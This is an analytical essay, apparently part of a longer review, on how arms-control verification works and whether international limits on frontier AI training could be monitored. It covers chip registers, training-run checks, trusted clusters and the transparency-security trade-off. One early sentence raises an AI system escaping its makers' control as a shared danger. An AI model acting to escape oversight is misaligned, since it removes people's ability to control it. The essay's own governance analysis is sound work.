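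A rival that had fallen behind in AI could still retaliate by imposing sanctions, sabotaging data centres or, in the worst case, threatening war. Having a better model wouldn't automatically protect the leading state from nuclear missiles. Whether states would retaliate in these ways is less certain, as Morrow found little sign that warring states answered a breach on one issue with a breach on another. An AI agreement might need to spell out such responses in advance, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Fear of a shared danger could also help keep states to the agreement, because a permanent lead is worth less if the AI system that secures it may escape its makers' control.

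The most practical reply is that even a decisive lead takes time to build, so the victim can respond if it notices before the work is finished. Suppose a state needs eight months to get from the permitted limit to a decisive system. A rival that discovers the breach after three months has five left to restart its own programme or stop the other one, which lowers *p* for any state thinking of cheating. Discovery after nine months would be too late. A low cap on training compute lengthens the time needed, because the cheating state starts further from its goal. Better algorithms shorten it, as would a large stock of AI chips that the state could redirect at once.

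## How does verification work, and why do states resist it?

How quickly a government learns of a breach depends on how the evidence reaches it. In trade, governments often learn of breaches without looking for them, because an exporter who runs into an illegal tariff complains to its own government. Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that states can leave much of the monitoring to the victims of a breach if those victims can easily notice it and their governments want to protect them. A secret weapons programme has no victims until somebody uses the weapon, so rival states have to look for it. But the best ways of looking also give a rival information that has nothing to do with the agreement.

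### From satellites to surprise visits

States can monitor each other without permission by using their own satellites, tracking missile test flights by radar and intercepting radio signals. Diplomats call these tools national technical means. They suited the Cold War because nuclear systems were large and fixed (Chayes, 2021, *Arms Control and Verification*). According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements counted launchers, which satellites could see, rather than warheads, because counting warheads would have required on-site inspections that Moscow refused.

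In a data exchange, each side tells the other how many of the weapons limited by the treaty it has, what types they are and where they are kept. A government can lie, but the list gives the other side something to check. It also makes cheating easier to prove, since a missile at a base that isn't on the list is a violation in itself.

Sensors continuously monitor one thing. About 300 stations around the world check for shock waves from nuclear tests and sample the air for debris. Inside civilian nuclear plants, cameras and seals help detect tampering with stored material between inspectors' visits.

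In routine inspections, inspectors visit the sites a state has declared, measure what is there and compare it with the state's accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, had been doing this for over five decades when the Carnegie Endowment (2011) reviewed its experience. These visits can confirm that nothing is missing from a declared plant, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably do so at an undeclared site.

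The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows challenge inspections, in which any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may not refuse, though it can cover up sensitive equipment. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. One likely reason is that the accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

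In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no major failures in the best verification systems for non-proliferation, American–Russian arms limits and test bans, which combine several of these tools. Each system caught any serious cheating that is known to have occurred. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret plants before 1991, which persuaded governments to give the inspectors more power.

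### How much a monitor has to see

States seldom use these tools to limit their weapons, which is odd if the tools work this well. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole story, because a state could end the secrecy by letting its rival inspect. They built a model to find out what stops states from doing this.

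In the model, state B could arm in secret, and state A would suffer if it did. Without a deal B arms, and A may respond with an arms race or a war, which is expensive for both. A deal saves those costs, and the saving, *S*, is the most that A can offer B as a reward for keeping its word. (This *S* is a surplus, not the sucker's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.)

In each period B can cheat by investing in arms, at a cost of *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *l*. B then gains *G* from its new strength, and A learns of it at once. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability *t*. Whenever A finds out, the deal ends and B loses its reward. With *d* as the discount factor, a deal that relies only on A's own intelligence holds if

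*d*[*l* + *t*(1 − *l*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *dlG*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by B's chance of losing it. The right side is what B expects to gain from cheating, minus the cost.

Suppose *d* = 0.95, *l* = 0.2, *k* = 0.1 and *S* = 1. The left side is then 0.19 + 0.76*t*. If *G* = 4, the right side is −0.1 + 0.76, or 0.66, so *t* must be at least 0.47/0.76, or about 0.62. If *G* = 5, the right side is 0.85, so *t* must be at least about 0.87. A therefore needs a better view when B would gain more from the weapon.

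Speed matters too. With *G* = 4 and *l* = 0.1 instead of 0.2, a detection rate of 0.22 is enough. Battleships took years to build in open yards, which helps explain why the naval powers could limit them between the wars without inspectors.

The example assumes these values for illustration. In the full model, *S* and *G* both depend on what would happen without a deal, so they can't vary freely. In the example, with *S* fixed at 1, any *G* above about 5.5 would require a *t* greater than 1, which is impossible. Coe and Vaynman prove that this never happens in the full model, where some level of detection short of certainty is always enough.

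### Why B won't show everything

If state A's satellites and spies can't provide the necessary transparency *t*, state B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. But an inspector who visits a military base to check whether B is arming may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak the forces there are. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Without it, B would have no reason to keep inspectors out, and the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon.

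It puts an upper limit on access. Past that point, A has learned so much that it would do better to attack B, or to outbuild it, than to keep the deal. B can see this coming and has an alternative of its own, which is to shut the inspectors out and arm openly. A deal with inspectors holds only if there is enough to go round to make both sides prefer it:

1 + *dW* − *k* + *d*[*lN* + (1 − *l*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *d*).

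*W* is what A expects from a conflict after its inspectors have been inside B, *N* is what B expects once it has armed, and *V* is what B expects if it shuts the inspectors out and fails to arm. The right side is the total available for the two states to share, 1 per period forever, which is worth 20 when *d* = 0.95.

Let *N* = 13 and *V* = 9, so that B's gain from arming is again 4. Arming openly is then worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 9.8, or 9.21, to B, and the inequality holds if *W* is at most about 10.3. If A would expect 10 from a conflict without any access, the deal becomes unsafe for B once inspections improve A's prospects by more than about 0.3. The minimum detection rate is still 0.62, so whether the deal is safe for B depends on how much else the inspectors learn.

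| A's detection rate without access | What each extra 0.1 of detection adds to *W* | Highest detection rate B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | A deal without inspectors |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | About 0.9 | A deal with inspectors |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | About 0.45 | No deal |

(If whatever A gains from access is B's loss, inspections also raise the minimum slightly, to about 0.66 in the middle row.)

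The trade-off is worse when other secrets lie close to what inspectors have to see. Inspectors could check a ban on making bomb fuel by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning the fuel into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, since a small team can do that work quickly and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

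States often had good reason to fear giving away targets. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory to guard against surprise attack, but Moscow refused. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accepts that American leaders did fear such an attack. But the United States already had enough weapons to strike first at Soviet nuclear forces. It mainly lacked an accurate list of targets, which the flights would have supplied.

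A state may also resist inspections to hide its weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces because its stocks had run so low. A minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little it could do to keep that promise.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors. The United States took this as a sign of guilt, invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons programmes. Both governments would have been far better off with a deal in which Iraq stayed disarmed and proved it.

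Coe and Vaynman, who draw on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that no level of access would have satisfied both sides. Washington needed extensive access. Iraq had nearly built a bomb before the war and still had people who could try again, so *l* and *G* were both large. American intelligence was a poor substitute for inspection. It had missed much of the nuclear programme, and most of the germ weapons work came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

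But Saddam could not safely show inspectors much, because Washington was also trying to have him overthrown. The CIA placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, so an inspector who questioned its officers about germ weapons might learn how to get past his bodyguards. On tapes American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would put the regime in danger. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

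Some American intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself rather than weapons, but senior policymakers read each refusal as more evidence of a hidden programme.

The explanation is convincing for the late 1990s but less so for earlier years, when Iraq was still concealing weapons work and had reason to obstruct inspectors to avoid being caught. It also fits poorly with the months before the invasion. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 under the threat of invasion, and Iraq let them into the palaces. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted, but the invasion went ahead that month. A few months of access under threat couldn't show what Iraq would do in later years, so perhaps Washington still lacked the assurance it needed. But if some American leaders wanted Saddam gone whatever he was building, better inspections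 would not have prevented the war.

### The missile treaty that failed and then succeeded

The INF talks are a better test, because the same two governments negotiated over the same missiles twice. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. Soviet officials refused, believing the inspectors would study weapons outside the treaty. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded they couldn't accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

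In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators tried to limit what inspections would reveal. They asked for access to only one production plant and proposed a sensor at its exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not the technical details of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and accepted this. Soviet leaders also changed their minds. They came to suspect that their generals were trying to avoid embarrassment over waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little to change the balance of power.

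The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 used most of the tools described above. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave the other a list of its missiles and bases, watched the other destroy its missiles, and made short-notice visits to declared sites. American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. Neither side could demand to see a suspicious site that wasn't on the list. The inspections ended after 13 years, which limited how much either side could learn about the other's forces.

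Coe and Vaynman see a severe trade-off in the first round and a mild one in the second. The new sensor and the narrower inspections support this view, as does the fact that verification delayed the treaty in its last stages, after negotiators had settled the limits. But inspections were only part of the problem in the first round. The two sides also disagreed widely on how many missiles each could keep, and the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 because new American missiles were arriving in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted an agreement much more than his predecessors had. That may be why his government reconsidered the generals' objections. If so, the trade-off was milder partly because he wanted a treaty.

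### Telling a weapon from a civilian machine

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and graded each on two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If that is hard, a monitor has to look closely. The second is how many roles the technology plays in the armed forces and the economy. If it has many, inspecting one use closely reveals secrets about the others.

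| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: the best prospects | Warships, aircraft, tanks: possible with satellites or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft from 1970: a "dead zone" |

Nuclear inspections are possible because a reactor has little to do with a country's non-nuclear forces. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any danger to non-nuclear military secrets.

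Long-range missiles became easier to control as they changed. A proposed American–Soviet freeze failed in 1964. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the larger space rockets took off from well-known sites, and American negotiators dropped their demand. Coe and Vaynman credit this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stresses the physical differences between the rockets. Satellites improved and the rockets became more distinct in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

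Biological and chemical weapons are harder to fit into this scheme. Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in the dead zone, where they expect agreements to fail, but the Biological Weapons Convention exists. They count the treaty as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance with it. The chemical industry reaches into every part of the economy, but states accepted inspections of it in 1993. In this case, Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the narrow military role of chemical weapons. Both judgements are reasonable, but a theory that leaves this much room for judgement is hard to disprove.

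They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military AI will look much like civilian AI, with the differences deep in the software, and so many systems will depend on it that no state will want to open it to inspection. They conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of which ones they possess.

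That argument is strongest against a ban on military AI alone. If a limit applied to every large model, inspectors would not have to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, lorries as well as tanks. Such a ban would have been much easier to check, but it would have meant giving up every civilian lorry.

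### How much is enough?

Gallagher (2019) argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the necessary rate of detection is a political judgement, whereas in the models it is a fact about the weapon. In Gallagher's account, American governments have changed their minds about it without any matching change in the evidence. In the 1950s officials demanded nearly foolproof verification. Scholars around Harvard and MIT then argued that it was "adequate" to detect militarily significant cheating in time to prevent harm, and this became the standard for the SALT agreements. Reagan's officials replaced it with "effective" verification and wanted on-site inspections, because they thought even minor cheating could give Moscow an advantage.

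We can't choose between these standards by arithmetic. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter if each side openly has 5,000, but they could matter a great deal if each has 50. In 1961 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, inferred that the need for inspection would grow as arsenals shrank. Krass disagrees, because arsenals grew over the next two decades and demands for inspection still became stricter. He thinks suspicion rises and falls with the number of weapons, whereas Wiesner assumed it would stay the same.

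Governments can also accept a treaty without effective verification. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that when experts find effective verification impossible, the president and Congress must still decide whether to go ahead, as the Senate did when it approved the Biological Weapons Convention. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* reports that when George W. Bush's administration judged that nobody could effectively verify a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, the ban's supporters dismissed the finding as political. It also voices a suspicion that those supporters would call whatever they negotiated effective.

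*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using data from Uppsala University. START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. Treaties on the more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average than the others, but there are so many exceptions that Wan and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. Washington and Moscow could each insist on strict checks because neither was much weaker than the other.

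The ranking depends heavily on how Wan and colleagues weight its six components. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each get a weight of 2, so a treaty can make up for shallow inspections with many verification mechanisms. How automatically inspections start and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover each get 1.5. Wan and colleagues don't state the weights for the independence of inspectors and for national technical means, saying only that these count for less because they are institutional architecture that doesn't directly verify anything. That is a strange way to describe national technical means, which include the satellites used for most verification under SALT.

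The lowest scores are also odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores 17.35, below a germ weapons treaty that has no inspectors. Readers can change the weights in an online tool, which is useful, but no set of weights would make the score measure adequacy. Measuring adequacy requires comparing what a treaty lets a state see with how much its rival could gain by cheating, as Coe and Vaynman do.

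### Secrecy as an excuse

Many arms control scholars think the real obstacle is domestic opposition. On this view, officials who don't want a treaty rarely say so. Instead, they ask for inspections the other side is bound to refuse, or declare that no inspections could be good enough. Gallagher says that some of Reagan's officials, such as Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger, wanted to negotiate only for public relations and chose terms Moscow would hate. Reagan himself hoped the Soviet Union might accept inspections because it feared falling further behind.

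There is plenty of evidence that both sides used such tactics. Krass cites a count in which 20 of 22 American verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included some intrusive monitoring, but governments made many of these proposals expecting a refusal. During SALT I, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept this. American support for inspection was also limited. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like "to see Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

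The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how hard it is to tell whether a government's objection to inspections is its real reason for rejecting a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe treat the talks as a clear case of the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to tell the difference could expose vital secrets. Krass, writing a year later, cites an analysis which found that many of the same officials opposed any such ban in principle. Other experts had made a strong case that states could verify one. If he is right, the report to Congress is evidence of which arguments opponents found useful, and Vaynman and Volpe rely on it too heavily.

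Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, finds that states agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable checks won't be too burdensome. Talks fail partly because each side designs its checks to catch the other out, which encourages spying, and partly because opponents of a treaty deliberately make this problem worse.

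Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because of the trade-off. If inspections gave away no secrets, a government could offer enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. Coe and Vaynman add that even a politician who wants military superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal.

This reply assumes that more evidence would win the hawks over, but Krass describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. Students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When asked afterwards which worker needed closer watching, nearly all the students picked the one they had already been watching, apparently suspecting that he had worked only because he was watched. Governments may judge better than students, but an official who is already sure that the other side cheats can likewise treat a clean inspection as a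 sign that the cheating is happening elsewhere.

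## Could compliance with limits on AI be checked?

Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about inspecting AI are well founded for the software inside a weapon. Training a large model is easier to observe because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A monitor who knows where those chips are and how the state uses them can learn a good deal about what it has trained, but will find it much harder to learn what the state then does with the model.

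### What a rival can see from outside

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In a MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 plants that produce cutting-edge AI chips. If the governments that host these companies took part, monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

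Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need.

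How much this matters depends on the limit. An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them do about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> a day (10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400). They would take about 290 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, and three days to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A low cap leaves more time to respond to a breach, but much smaller data centres could break it, and those are the hardest for satellites to find.

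### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Under Daley's agreement to warn of large training runs, the United States and China would declare any run above a set size before it began and let monitors check it. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a company plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 20,000 of the 25,000 chips at one site. At the rate above, the run will take about 43 days.

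*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for, including the training code, the data and the finished model. The code and model are more sensitive than the number and location of the chips because they are the company's main assets, so they would go only into systems that can test them without showing them to anyone.

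Inspectors count the chips by comparing a random sample with the register. If 500 of the 25,000 were missing, a check of 150 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Cameras can watch the rest between visits. Neither method detects chips that were never registered, so monitors would also want to track chips from the factory.

The monitor then has to confirm the size of the training run. Companies save copies of a model as they train it. The monitor picks stretches between saved copies at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each stretch, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next copy. If a tenth of the stretches were false, checking 20 would expose at least one about 88% of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might produce records that pass this test without having done the training, and that researchers haven't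 finished the extra tests needed to catch such records.

Repeating the work can show that the declared run is genuine, but not that the site did nothing else. To check for other work, the monitor adds up the chips' time, using power meters to estimate how heavily they were used. Over 43 days, 25,000 chips provide 1,075,000 chip-days. Suppose the declared run uses 860,000 of these, as stated, and serving customers uses another 172,000. The remaining 43,000 chip-days are enough for about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is well below a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the monitor doesn't need to know what they were used for, but it would if the threshold were 10<sup>24</sup>.

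The monitor can check a model without taking a copy away. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small data centre where the monitor supplies and runs the computers while the host controls the building and everything that leaves it. The code and model go in, and a short answer comes out, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". An article on the website Lawfare explains that with such privacy-preserving methods, one side runs an agreed test on its own private data, and the other can be certain that the right test was run and the result is valid, but sees nothing else.

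Daley proposes that a technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments compare the company's records with the chip register and ask for access if they don't match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the monitor should be the rival state or a third party. A company has less reason to fear that a neutral body will steal its secrets, but such a body would take longer to set up and would have no spy agencies of its own. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

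The run in this example lasts six weeks, so a verdict that takes three months comes after the company has finished the model. Daley therefore wants records that the secretariat can check during training. Most of the equipment for this doesn't exist in a form that rival states would trust. The table gives estimates of how long each part would take to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the source of the last estimate, and the others are from Scher and Thiergart.

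| Step | Method | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register the chips | Owners report what they have and where | Under a year |
| Count the chips | Inspectors and cameras | Could start at once if the host agrees |
| Locate chips remotely, using added devices | A secure processor beside each existing chip | One to two years to develop, and about another to make and fit |
| Locate chips remotely, using new chips | Security features built in at the factory | At least two years, then over a year to replace most of the stock |
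| Confirm what a run did without exposing the model | Monitoring devices in data centres, plus one data centre that both sides trust | A few years of intense work |

### Six layers of evidence

A monitor who wants to catch any large violation has four jobs. It must confirm that declared runs took place as described, that they obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declarations. A cheat will exploit whichever job the monitor does worst, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle help with all four jobs.

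| Layer | How it works | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of what it ran | The clearest view of the work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Can be fitted to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the work | Simple devices that work from outside the chip | Imprecise, with unsolved problems in the analysis |
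| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Monitors question staff within an agreed scope | Almost ready to use | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Needs no consent from the other side | Third parties can't easily check it |

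The chip's own records would be the best evidence, but to rely on them the monitor would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed, made or held for years. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. There are now about five times that many chips in the world.

Adding a separate security device is cheaper, but both sides have to trust the device too. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest giving each device two processors, one from each bloc, that must agree before the device does anything. They also suggest that testers take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the testers would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

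The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Witnesses also protect the technical layers, because tampering with equipment takes people, who could report it. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, carefully chosen group, and Baker and colleagues expect projects to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

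Combining verification layers can make up for the faults of each. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time, above the 62% that the deal in Coe and Vaynman's model needed. The combined chance would be lower if the layers failed for the same reason, as several could. For example, neither a power meter nor a network tap would catch a violation at a site that nobody knows about.

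### What exists now, and what needs years of work

The Oxford and MIRI surveys appear to disagree about how soon states could check a limit on AI. In the Oxford survey, Harack and colleagues say that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. In the MIRI survey, Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to do it very soon, but also say that the vast majority of the methods reviewed need years of research first.

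The two papers differ mostly on how much intrusion governments would accept. Scher and Thiergart assume leaders are so alarmed that they cooperate in a worldwide version of the US response to the September 11 attacks. Such leaders might let inspectors do by hand the checks that technology can't yet do discreetly. Harack and colleagues are deliberately more pessimistic. They assume that companies can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Access for inspectors can replace technology only where governments don't mind what else the inspectors learn, and the history of arms control suggests that governments usually do mind. For an agreement in the next year or two, Harack and colleagues' answer therefore seems closer to the truth, unless a severe shock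 changes what governments will tolerate.

It is also unclear when the five years begin. Baker and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, most of the specific technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work. Research has picked up since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is schematic and does not address undeclared chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look at checks that could be ready in about a year, covering where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The checks are intended for American export controls, though Avellar and Grunewald say they could also help to monitor an international agreement. China might need persuading to accept them, since it is the main target of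 those controls.

Researchers from both countries are at least working on the problem together. On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check, and describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by their names, these would rely on inspectors, cryptographic records and monitoring devices in data centres, respectively. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

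The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it fits the conclusion of Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Verification has also drawn interest on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That may be true of a single well-defined computation, but a nationwide system that can withstand a government determined to deceive it would be much harder to build.

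### Is computation the right thing to measure?

A FLOP threshold limits the computation used to train a model, but governments care about what the model can do. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, and a company could train it without declaring anything. Governments could lower the threshold, but then they would have to monitor many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could still track new chips and watch known data centres under a much lower threshold, but that they would lose the ability to find hidden sites first.

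Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold can hold back a capability forever. They think monitoring can provide time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before everyone has those models. Governments could extend that time by also limiting chip production.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a full pause might gain. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both then agree to pause, but computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that secretly restarts moves faster the longer the pause has lasted. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The other side has less time to respond, so it needs better monitoring, which costs more. After 18.9 months, this catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter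 cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would have prevented the two countries from making the deal at all. Either way, the pause falls well short of the five years proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in the plan that Gan tests. These results use one set of invented values, and Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets it reveals. But any pause that doesn't restrict chip production gets harder to monitor every month, which is the reason for the decline.

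A company can also get new capabilities without a new training run, because "reasoning" models do better when they use more computation on each answer. Daley concludes that training runs are a useful warning sign for now, but that governments will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Testing what models can do would be better, but Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so a monitor might correctly confirm that a model had passed a test that failed to detect the danger.

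Limits are also hard to check because a trained model is a file that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can use it. If inspectors discover an undeclared training run a month after it ends, they may not be able to eliminate the model as they could dismantle a missile, because copies may be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping powerful models inside data centres with very strong security and monitoring those buildings closely. This could work for models governments know about, provided nobody has already stolen them.

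### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

The same data centre may train commercial models, run a company's products and do military work. A monitor who only wants to know the size of a training run may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they have been. According to Daley, the answers also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Daley argues that AI worsens this familiar trade-off between transparency and security, because the tools that help a monitor detect cheating also help it work out these other secrets.

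Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so worsen the fear of spying. Better software might restore some certainty, but it also makes it harder to tell what a rival could learn from the data, including data it has stored to analyse with future tools.

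Coe and Vaynman's model shows how this could happen. In the earlier example of a deal with inspectors, state A's own detection rate was 0.3, the deal needed 0.62, and state B could safely allow up to 0.9. If A gets better AI tools, its own detection rate rises to 0.4, but each extra 0.1 from inspections now improves its prospects in a conflict by 0.2 instead of 0.05. The most B can safely allow falls to about 0.55, below the required 0.62, so the deal fails even though A has become better at monitoring. If the tools had raised A's own detection rate above 0.62, A would have needed no inspections and the deal would have held.

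The main question is whether AI helps more with watching from outside or with drawing conclusions from access. Satellites can't show what a chip is computing, which suggests that Daley is right to worry, but nobody has measured either effect.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need isn't enough. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole agreement against a hostile state, and no filter can control what a rival learns from its own spies.

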